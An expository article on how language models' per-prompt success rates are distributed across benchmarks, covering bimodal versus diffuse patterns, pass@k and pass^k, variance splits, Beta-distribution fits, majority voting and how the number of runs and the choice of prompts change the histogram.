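# Distributions of per-prompt success rates: what bimodal and diffuse patterns show about the reliability of language models on reasoning tasks

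## Success rates per prompt and the two patterns they form

A large language model can answer the same question differently each time, so ten attempts may produce seven correct answers and three wrong ones. The model's success rate on a question is the long-run share of its answers that are correct. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers or automatic checks. Each question has its own success rate, and researchers can plot these rates as a histogram. In a bimodal pattern, most rates are near 0 or near 1, so the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds on each of those questions. In a diffuse pattern, a large share of the rates are far from both 0 and 1. Some researchers take a diffuse pattern as a sign that the model reasons unstably.

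### Why repeated answers differ

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. If one token has probability 0.8 and the only other option has 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different pick early in a calculation can change everything after it.

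Commercial services often return different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make every repetition identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server traffic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

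In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task as agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a database. They set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the models still often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, don't let users control the temperature, so the researchers kept the providers' default settings for those.

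### From single runs to a histogram

A prompt here is one benchmark question or task in one fixed wording. A run is one independent attempt by the model at a prompt. The success rate *p* of a prompt is the probability that a run on it is correct, given a fixed model and fixed sampling settings. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the correct texts the model could write. An early example appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. It shows three problems from one benchmark on which the same model had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

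An analyst estimates *p*, which can't be observed directly, by running the model on the prompt one or more times and dividing the number of correct runs by the total. This fraction is the measured success rate, and the histogram shows how many prompts have rates in each bin. The number of runs per prompt limits the histogram's resolution. Five runs allow six possible rates (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), while one run allows only 0 and 1, so a histogram from single runs would look perfectly bimodal whatever the model was like.

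The usual headline score leaves out all of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a question as a fixed mean plus a random part that averages out to zero. With right-or-wrong marking, the fixed mean is *p*. The benchmark score averages over the questions, so it estimates the average of *p*, which researchers call pass@1. Very different sets of success rates can have the same average. Rabanser and colleagues make this point about agents, noting that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

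### The two-level model and "stable behavior"

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, describe benchmarking as two layers of chance:

$$p_i \sim \mathbb{P}(\mu, \sigma; \theta), \qquad y_{i,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

In the upper layer, the success rate $p_i$ of each prompt *i* is drawn from an unknown distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the lower layer, each run *j* on that prompt is a biased coin toss with probability $p_i$ of being correct, and $y_{i,j}$ is 1 if the run is correct and 0 if it is not. The symbol θ stands for the model and its sampling settings. A success rate depends on θ as well as the prompt, so the same question can have a different *p* for another model, or for the same model at another temperature.

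The share of correct runs on a prompt estimates its $p_i$, and the share over all runs on all prompts estimates μ, the quantity the headline score measures. The histogram of measured rates approximates the distribution in the upper layer. The model assumes that runs on the same prompt are independent and that each prompt's rate is drawn independently of the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail, since several prompts can come from the same subject or source.

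They define "stable behavior" as a distribution of success rates with high concentrations near 0 and 1 and little in between. High density in between indicates "high randomness". They drew 50 runs per prompt from four open models on four benchmarks and concluded that models "resemble random samplers" on prompts that require strong reasoning.

A model can be "stable" in this sense without being accurate, because a prompt with *p* = 0 counts towards stability exactly as much as a prompt with *p* = 1. A model that failed every question every time would be perfectly stable. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 100 programming problems and found a milder case. Under the more detailed of their two prompt templates, the lightweight model Qwen-Turbo passed only 34.4% of its runs, yet it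 solved 32% of the problems on all five attempts. Its results were among the weakest and most polarized in the study. The symbol σ can cause similar confusion because it measures differences between prompts, not between runs. For a given average score, the more "stable" model therefore has the larger σ.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each score 60% on a benchmark of 100 prompts. The bimodal model has *p* = 1 on 60 prompts and *p* = 0 on the other 40. The diffuse model has *p* = 0.6 on every prompt. Its true rates are identical rather than spread out, but it counts as diffuse here because they are all well between 0 and 1. Both models have the same pass@1, but two other measures distinguish them.

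Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs on a prompt is correct, averaged over prompts. Chen and colleagues popularised it for programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from many attempts, and credited Kulal and colleagues (2019) with using it earlier. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* runs are correct, also averaged over prompts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right every time. If *p* is a prompt's success rate, pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over prompts, and pass^k is the average of $p^k$. At *k* = 1 both equal pass@1.

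Over four runs, the bimodal model solves the same 60 prompts every time and never solves the other 40, so its count is 60 whether a prompt must be solved at least once or all four times. The diffuse model has a 0.4⁴, or about 0.03, chance of failing a given prompt all four times and a 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, chance of solving it all four times.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bimodal model (*p* = 1 on 60 prompts, 0 on 40) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
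| Diffuse model (*p* = 0.6 on all 100) | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

A user of the bimodal model soon learns which types of task it can do. Repeating a prompt doesn't help, because the answer will be right or wrong as before, but once a type of task has worked, the user can keep giving it to the model. The 40 failing prompts need a different tool or a person. A user of the diffuse model can't learn which tasks to give it, because any prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If the user can check answers easily, say by running a program against tests, four attempts will almost always produce at least one correct answer. If checking is difficult, the model is much less useful, because any single answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and the user can't predict from the question whether it will be. A company that ran the same task on four successive days would see it succeed on all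 four only about one time in eight.

Rabanser and colleagues summarize this contrast with a score for what they call outcome consistency. They compute $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ for each task, where $\hat{p}$ is the measured success rate, and average over tasks. This equals 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails at a task and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The bimodal model would score 1 and the diffuse model 0.04 if the true success rates were used in place of $\hat{p}$.

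Real models fall between these extremes. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4.1 passed about 60% of its runs and solved about 47% of the problems on all five attempts. The bimodal model would have solved 60% on all five and the diffuse model about 8%, so GPT-4.1 was much closer to the bimodal one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.70%. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so about 78% of the tasks were intermittent, with some runs right and some wrong. Some of that variation may have come from the simulated customer the agents dealt with, whose replies could also change between attempts.

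Studies of this kind estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs on a prompt were correct, the standard estimators are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimators consider all the ways of choosing *k* of the *n* runs and calculate the share with at least one success and the share with only successes. Chen and colleagues show that substituting the measured rate for *p* in the formulas gives biased results for pass@k. The estimators also require interchangeable runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's runs are interchangeable only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, an agent that cancels a booking on its first attempt faces a different task on its second unless someone resets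 the database.

### A different quantity: the spread of total scores

Researchers also use "instability" to mean how much the total score changes when the whole benchmark is repeated, which the per-prompt histogram does not show. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ReasonBENCH* by repeating six benchmarks 30 times for each of a range of models and reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or of searching among its partial answers). They use "run" for one complete pass over a benchmark, not one attempt at one prompt, and "Run Noise" for the variance of the total scores between runs, after rescaling to make benchmarks comparable. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so running each strategy once would have carried a fair chance of ranking them wrongly.

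The two quantities are related, but neither can substitute for the other. The bimodal model scores exactly 60% on each pass over the 100 prompts. The diffuse model's score varies with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, because 100 tosses of a weighted coin do not always produce 60 heads. On 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation would be only about half a point. The score would look very steady even though each answer was as uncertain as before, so a narrow spread of scores is not evidence of a bimodal histogram. Potatmitis and colleagues leave the variation within single problems to future work, but their breakdown of the variance gives some hint of its size. Differences between passes explained about 1% of the variance, and roughly a quarter remained after they had accounted for the benchmark, the system, the item and the combinations of these. That remainder would include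 differences between repeated answers to the same item.

### Rival readings of a diffuse histogram

The two-level model describes a diffuse histogram but does not explain it. Zhang and colleagues favour unstable reasoning as the explanation. In their view, a prompt that requires many steps gives the language model many places to take a different path, and some paths end in the wrong answer. Because chance affects which path the model takes, more prompts have success rates in the middle of the histogram.

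The same paper also calls *p* a difficulty score, with higher values meaning that the prompt is easier for that model. It suggests that GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, produces a more polarized histogram because it is easier and needs shorter reasoning. Taken alone, this explanation implies that diffuse patterns come from harder tasks. Prompts in the middle would then be near the limit of what the model can do, and a shift towards the middle would reflect the choice of questions rather than a special defect in how the model reasons.

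The shape may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Too few runs make the rates imprecise, and faulty answer keys cause correct answers to be counted as failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Sampling settings can also change the shape. Miller imagines a true-or-false test that a model answers with a single token, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so every rate above one half becomes 1, every rate below it becomes 0, and the histogram becomes perfectly bimodal.

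## What the shape implies for retries, votes and repeated success

An analyst who knows how a model's per-prompt success rates are distributed can calculate how often the model will repeat a success and how much retries will help, even without knowing what made the distribution diffuse. Predicting the effect of majority voting also requires some information about the wrong answers.

### Variance between and within prompts

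A single run of the model on a randomly chosen prompt scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The average of this score is μ, the headline score, and its variance is μ(1−μ) regardless of the histogram's shape. Part of the variance comes from the choice of prompt, and the rest comes from randomness between runs on the same prompt.

On a prompt with success rate *p*, the luck of the run contributes a variance of *p*(1−*p*). This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 at both ends. Its average over prompts, written with the symbol 𝔼, is

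$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = \mu - \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \mu - (\mu^2 + \sigma^2) = \mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the success rates. Moving σ² to the other side gives the split:

$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "data variance" for what Zhang and colleagues call "between-prompt" variance, and "prediction variance" for what they call "within-prompt" variance. The between-prompt share is σ² divided by μ(1−μ). It is 1 if every success rate is 0 or 1, and 0 if all prompts have the same rate.

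*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on another, which makes up the rest. Its average success rate is 0.35, so the total variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.228. The within-prompt part is 0.16 because both tasks have *p*(1−*p*) = 0.16. The remaining 0.068 lies between the tasks, so the between-prompt share is about 0.30.

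Users can also use the share to estimate how likely a success is to repeat. If a model has just succeeded on a randomly chosen prompt, the probability that it will succeed again on that prompt is μ + *s*(1−μ), where *s* is the share. In the example this is 0.54, compared with 0.35 before the first success. The probability stays at μ if the share is 0 and rises to 1 if the share is 1.

A reliable model can have a low share. A model with *p* = 0.95 on every prompt has a share of 0, because its failures are equally likely on any prompt. Its outcome consistency score, as defined by Rabanser and colleagues, would be 0.81 out of 1. That score equals 1 minus four times the within-prompt variance, so it rises as a model approaches perfect accuracy. The two measures agree when the average is 0.5 and can differ widely at other averages.

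The split also determines how much an evaluator gains by running each prompt several times. With *n* prompts and *k* runs on each, the variance of the benchmark score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{k}\right)$$

if the aim is to estimate performance on the wider population of tasks from which the prompts came. Extra runs reduce only the within-prompt term. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. The standard error of the average was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which made the estimate look almost three times as precise as it was. If the aim is only to know the score on those particular 20 tasks, the between-prompt term drops out and enough runs can make the error as small as desired.

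### The Beta family

Statisticians often describe success rates with the Beta distribution, whose density is

$$f(p) \propto p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

The parameter *a* controls the shape near 0 and *b* controls it near 1. If both are below 1, the density is U-shaped. If both equal 1, it is flat, and if both are above 1, it has a single peak between 0 and 1. If only *a* is below 1, the success rates cluster only near 0, as they do for a weak model on a hard benchmark.

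The mean of a Beta distribution is *a*/(*a*+*b*) and its variance is μ(1−μ)/(*a*+*b*+1). Dividing the variance by μ(1−μ) gives a between-prompt share of

$$\frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

A smaller *a*+*b* therefore means a more bimodal distribution, as Wang notes. Every U-shaped Beta distribution has a share above one third. Wang fits measured benchmarks with *a* = μ and *b* = 1−μ, which gives a share of one half at any average score.

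Distributions with different shapes can have the same share. If a quarter of prompts have *p* = 0, a quarter have *p* = 1 and half have *p* = 0.5, the share is one half, the same as for Beta(0.5, 0.5), but the histogram has three spikes instead of a U shape.

### Repeating a success and retrying a failure

For independent runs, pass^k is the average of $p^k$ over prompts, and pass@k is one minus the average of $(1-p)^k$. Using the headline score μ in place of the individual rates makes repeated success look rarer than it is and retries look more useful than they are, unless all prompts have the same $p$. Four distributions with an average of 0.5 show how large the difference can be.

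| Distribution of success rates | Between-prompt share | pass^4 | pass@4 | pass^20 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All *p* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Half *p* = 0, half *p* = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a given mean success rate μ, pass^k rises and pass@k falls as the distribution becomes more bimodal. With two runs, pass^2 and pass@2 always add up to 2μ, so among models with the same headline score, one that succeeds on both runs more often must gain less from a second try.

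The table helps interpret Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3.8-27B on business tasks. The model's average was close to 50%, and its pass^20 of 0.11 and pass@20 of 0.89 lie between the uniform and Beta(0.5, 0.5) rows, closer to Beta(0.5, 0.5). Within the Beta family, that means a mildly U-shaped distribution, even though most tasks were intermittent. A task with *p* = 0.95 has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, so many tasks can be intermittent while many success rates are near 0 or 1.

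The shape also affects what a user should conclude from a streak. After four successes in a row on one prompt, the chance of a fifth is 50% if all prompts have *p* = 0.5, 83% under the uniform distribution and 90% under Beta(0.5, 0.5). After four failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 50%, 17% and 10%, respectively.

When a reliable checker is available, the model with the lower average score can be the better choice. Wang compares a model that solves every question 10% of the time with one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. With the checker and enough attempts, the first model solves everything, while the second stays at 50%. The first model overtakes the second at seven attempts per question.

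These calculations assume that runs are independent and that *p* stays fixed. The assumption fails if a model sees its earlier errors and learns from them. It can also fail less visibly, for example if a provider switches between two versions of a model and a prompt has *p* = 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. If the long-run rate is 0.5, four independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. If all four attempts reach the same version, that chance falls to 67%, while the chance that all four succeed rises from 6% to 33%.

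### Majority voting

Pass@k measures how much retries help someone who can recognise a correct answer. When answers can't be checked, a common alternative is majority voting, or self-consistency. Software runs the model several times on the same prompt and returns the most frequent final answer, which need not have more than half the votes.

Over many runs, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer wins. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the chance of the correct answer beating a given wrong answer tends to 1 if the correct answer is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if the two are equally probable. With enough votes, a prompt's success rate therefore approaches 1 if the correct answer is the model's most probable answer, and 0 if a wrong answer is more probable.

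If the success rate is above one half, the correct answer will win the vote given enough samples. Below one half, the outcome depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) treats questions with only two possible answers as the worst case, since all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If the wrong answers all differ from one another, a correct answer that appears only 20% of the time can win.

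*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with a pool of 20 answers, of which eight are correct and identical. If the 12 wrong answers also agree, a vote among nine answers drawn from the pool is right 20.5% of the time. If all the wrong answers are different, it is right 97.8% of the time. The measured success rate is 0.4 in both cases, so a histogram of success rates can't show whether voting will help.

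The effect of voting on a whole benchmark can be just as varied. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average without voting is 50%. On yes-or-no questions, the correct answer gets the most votes on half the prompts, so unlimited voting leaves the average unchanged. On four-option questions with errors divided equally among the three wrong answers, the correct answer gets the most votes whenever *p* is above one quarter, so unlimited voting raises the average to 75%.

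The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that this number grows as one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many votes. On a yes-or-no question with *p* = 0.6, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 runs and about 98% with 101. In Wang's example, a model with *p* = 0.6 on every question and one with *p* = 0.9 both reach 100% with enough votes, so voting can remove a large difference in average accuracy.

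On some prompts, voting reinforces an error. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that on 6.6% of problems the model produced the correct answer at least once but a more frequent mistake outvoted it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared 64 votes with a single run and found that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems it gave to small models. It also found that neither agreement among the answers nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which problems would benefit from voting. Strong agreement can mean that the model is reliably right or that it keeps making the same mistake.

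More runs can therefore help retries and hurt votes on the same prompt. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that if the correct answer is possible but a wrong one is more probable, the chance that at least one run is correct rises towards 1 as runs are added, while the accuracy of the vote falls towards 0. Apart from ties, voting over enough runs pushes the accuracy on every prompt towards 0 or 1. Any histogram of voted answers therefore becomes bimodal in the long run, so its shape is not evidence that the individual runs were stable.

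### Why the average improves slowly with retries

On a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, because each attempt multiplies it by 1−*p*. With *p* = 0.1, that chance is 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100. The average over a benchmark often falls far more slowly.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this difference with 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Their data contained 10,000 attempts per problem from models in the Pythia family, a series of small open models. They followed −log(pass@k), which is close to the unsolved share of the benchmark once that share is small. On each problem it fell exponentially with *k*, as theory predicts. For the benchmark average it followed a power law:

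$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx A\,k^{-\gamma}$$

The exponent γ ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The fitted curve for the largest model gives a success rate of about 1.6% on the first attempt and 87% after 10,000 attempts.

The slow improvement comes from the hardest prompts. After *k* attempts, the model has probably solved most prompts whose success rate is well above 1/*k*, so those still unsolved mostly have rates of about 1/*k* or less. The average then depends on how many such prompts the benchmark contains. If the density of success rates near 0 is proportional to $p^{\gamma-1}$, the fraction of prompts with success rates below 1/*k* is proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$, and so is the fraction still unsolved.

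Schaeffer and colleagues prove this relationship in both directions. For large *k*,

$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\gamma-1} \text{ near } p=0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad -\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(\gamma)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where *C* is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The proof from right to left requires a density that behaves smoothly near 0 and no group of prompts with *p* exactly 0. If 10% of prompts were truly impossible for the model, pass@k would level off at 90% instead of approaching 100%.

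For a Beta distribution, the exponent is *a*, so the unsolved share falls roughly as 1/*k* under the uniform distribution and as 1/√*k* under Beta(0.5, 0.5). Solving 99% of prompts takes seven attempts if every prompt has *p* = 0.5, 99 under the uniform distribution and about 3,200 under Beta(0.5, 0.5), and it is impossible if half the prompts have *p* = 0.

An ordinary histogram hides the differences near 0 and 1 that matter most for repeated attempts. Many of the distributions that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted had a maximum success rate of only about 0.01 or 0.1, so a histogram with ten bars would put nearly all of those prompts in the first bar, combining prompts that need 20 attempts with prompts that need 20,000. For large k, pass^k depends on how many prompts have success rates extremely close to 1, and the last bar does not distinguish 0.95 from 0.9999.

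A power law is also not necessarily a general property of language models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it may arise because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers may be more likely to study cases where a striking pattern appears.

### Forecasting the effect of many retries

Measuring pass@k directly requires at least *k* runs on every prompt, which takes a lot of compute when *k* is in the thousands. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast pass@k from far fewer runs by first estimating the distribution of success rates.

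The usual method is to calculate pass@k for small values of *k*, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them to larger *k*. Kazdan and colleagues identify several faults in this method. The points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The benchmark may not follow a power law at all, or may follow one only at large *k*, in which case the early points have the wrong slope. In their tests, the extended line often predicted success rates above 100%.

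Their alternative assumes that each prompt's success rate comes from a Beta distribution. The probability of seeing *c* correct answers in *n* runs on a prompt is then

$$\Pr(c \mid n) = \binom{n}{c}\frac{B(a+c,\; b+n-c)}{B(a,b)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. A computer finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed counts most probable, and the forecast is

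$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{B(a,\, b+k)}{B(a,b)}$$

Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4.5, so the average success rate is 10%. The forecast pass@100 is about 80%. If every prompt had a success rate of exactly 10%, pass@100 would be almost 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues also allocate their runs unevenly. They give each new run to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. A forecast for hundreds of attempts depends heavily on whether a prompt's success rate is 0.01 or 0.001, but hardly on whether it is 0.25 or 0.75, because the model will almost certainly solve the prompt at either of the higher rates.

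They tested the forecasts on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 runs per problem as a reference. Their method came closest to the measured values across the models and datasets. An earlier method, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to fit the distribution, consistently underestimated those values at large *k*.

The method also assumes fresh runs with a fixed *p*, so it does not cover systems that repair their answers using feedback from earlier attempts. Its Beta distribution places every *p* strictly between 0 and 1, so the forecast approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, even if the benchmark contains tasks the model can never do. The reference data can't show whether such tasks exist, because 10,000 runs can't reliably distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero.

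### How the choice of prompts changes the shape

All these results take the distribution of success rates as given, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that changing either the mix of tasks or the agent can change it. A simple model of difficulty shows how a benchmark designer could turn a bimodal pattern into a diffuse one, or the reverse, without changing the language model.

The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), which is 0 at *p* = 0.5, about 2.2 at *p* = 0.9 and about −2.2 at *p* = 0.1. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, treats the log-odds as a test-taker's ability minus a question's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues note that item response theory is a special case of their two-level model.

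Suppose the log-odds, *x*, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *v*, so the average prompt is one that the model solves half the time. Converting log-odds to success rates divides the normal density by *p*(1−*p*). The logarithm of the resulting density is

$$\log f = -\frac{x^2}{2v} - \log\big(p(1-p)\big) + \text{constant}$$

and its slope with respect to *x* is

$$-\frac{x}{v} + \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)$$

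where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A peak or trough in the histogram requires a slope of zero, which means *x* = *v* tanh(*x*/2). One solution is always *x* = 0. Near that point tanh(*x*/2) is about *x*/2, so the right-hand side is about *vx*/2. If *v* is below 2, the right-hand side is always closer to zero than *x* is, so there is no other solution and the histogram has a single peak at *p* = 0.5. If *v* is above 2, two more solutions appear, one on each side. The centre becomes a trough and the histogram has two peaks.

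Success rates can have two peaks even when the log-odds have only one, because success rates cannot go below 0 or above 1. Log-odds from 3 to 5 cover a wide range of difficulty but correspond to success rates between 0.95 and 0.99. At the threshold where a second peak appears, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 1.4, and roughly two thirds of prompts have success rates between 20% and 80%. With a variance of 4, the peaks are at about 0.02 and 0.98. If the average prompt has a success rate above or below 0.5, the variance must be larger before a second peak appears.

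The shape therefore depends as much on the benchmark's spread of difficulty as on the model. If the standard deviation of the log-odds is 1, about 83% of prompts have success rates between 0.2 and 0.8. If a wider range of difficulty raises it to 3, only about 36% do. The same happens without a normal distribution. If a model solves each of 100 prompts 60% of the time, adding 200 sums that it always gets right and 200 problems that it never solves puts four fifths of the prompts at success rates of 0 or 1. The between-prompt share of the variance rises from 0 to 0.81, but the model is no more reliable on the original 100. Removing very easy and very hard prompts to make a benchmark more informative makes the same model look diffuse.

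On questions that the model answers with one of two tokens, halving the temperature also widens the spread across prompts, because it doubles each prompt's log-odds and so quadruples their variance. If the log-odds on a benchmark had a variance of 1 at temperature 1, they would have a variance of 4 at temperature 0.5, enough to turn one peak in the distribution of success rates into two.

Many versions of item response theory also include a slope, which describes how sharply success falls as questions get harder. The variance of the log-odds is the square of the slope times the variance of the difficulties. A model with a slope of 1 therefore produces the same histogram on a benchmark whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 as a model with a slope of one half does on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 2. This means a diffuse pattern can come from a model whose performance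 declines gradually as tasks get harder, or from a benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model's success rates.

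## How measurement choices distort the histogram

The calculations so far use true success rates, but an analyst sees only counts of correct runs. Those counts depend on the number of runs per prompt, the method of choosing tokens and the benchmark's grading rules. The histogram's shape also depends on whether each data point is a single prompt or a group of prompts.

### The number of runs

Over four runs, a prompt with *p* = 0.5 can produce 16 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. One sequence has no successes, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four. The table shows the expected share of prompts with each number of successes when every prompt has *p* = 0.5, and for three other distributions with the same average success rate.

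| Distribution of success rates | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All *p* = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Half *p* = 0, half *p* = 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With a single run per prompt, all four rows would look the same, with half the prompts answered correctly. Four runs are enough to tell the extreme cases apart. The share of prompts with mixed results (one to three successes) is 88% if all *p* = 0.5, 60% for the uniform distribution, 45% for Beta(0.5, 0.5) and zero for the perfectly bimodal case.

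Real benchmarks differ almost as much. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests agents that use a scientific simulator on 200 multiple-choice questions. Over four runs, GPT-5.1 had mixed results on 59% of the questions, close to the 60% expected from a uniform distribution of success rates. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 software issues, where the model also had to produce machine-checked proofs. In the settings that gave the model a specification, only 4% to 6% of the issues had mixed results.

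Small counts say little about any single prompt. The chance that a prompt fails *k* times in a row is $(1-p)^k$, so the highest success rate that would still produce such a streak 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

If a prompt fails in every run, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 53% for 4 runs, 39% for 6, 14% for 20 and 6% for 50. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which studies language models as judges of other models' answers, gives a similar range of roughly 0 to 45% for an item with no wins in five runs. By symmetry, six successes out of six are compatible with a success rate as low as 61%. An analyst needs 29 straight failures to be 95% confident that a prompt belongs in the 0–10% range of the histogram.

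Running each prompt only a few times puts too many prompts at the two ends of the histogram. It can also move prompts toward the middle. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.95 has a 17% chance of succeeding in exactly three of four runs, which would place it at 0.75. But a prompt with a true rate of exactly 0 or 1 can never give a mixed result, so counting noise alone can't produce a broad middle.

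Zhang and colleagues found diffuse patterns with 50 runs per prompt. With that many runs, the standard deviation of a measured rate is about 0.07 if *p* = 0.5 and 0.03 if *p* = 0.95. This error would blur the histogram slightly, but it could not spread prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 across the whole interval, so too few runs is a poor explanation for their result.

Many evaluators use far fewer runs because they only want the average score. The job-search company Indeed, for example, recommends three or five runs per input for calculating confidence intervals around a model's accuracy. Three or five runs are reasonable for estimating the average but too few to establish the shape of the distribution.

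### Correcting the measured spread

Chance makes measured success rates more spread out than the true ones. If every prompt has *p* = 0.5, the true variance σ² is zero, but rates measured from four runs have a variance of 0.25/4, or about 0.06. More generally, if the true between-prompt share is *s*, the uncorrected share from *k* runs is on average about

$$s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

With one run this is always 1. With five runs, a true share of 0.5 comes out as 0.6.

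Wang removes the excess by estimating the within-prompt noise from the same runs and subtracting it:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\,\mathrm{mean}\big[\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\big]$$

The divisor is *k*−1 because $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is on average smaller than $p(1-p)$. With two runs, it is on average half as large.

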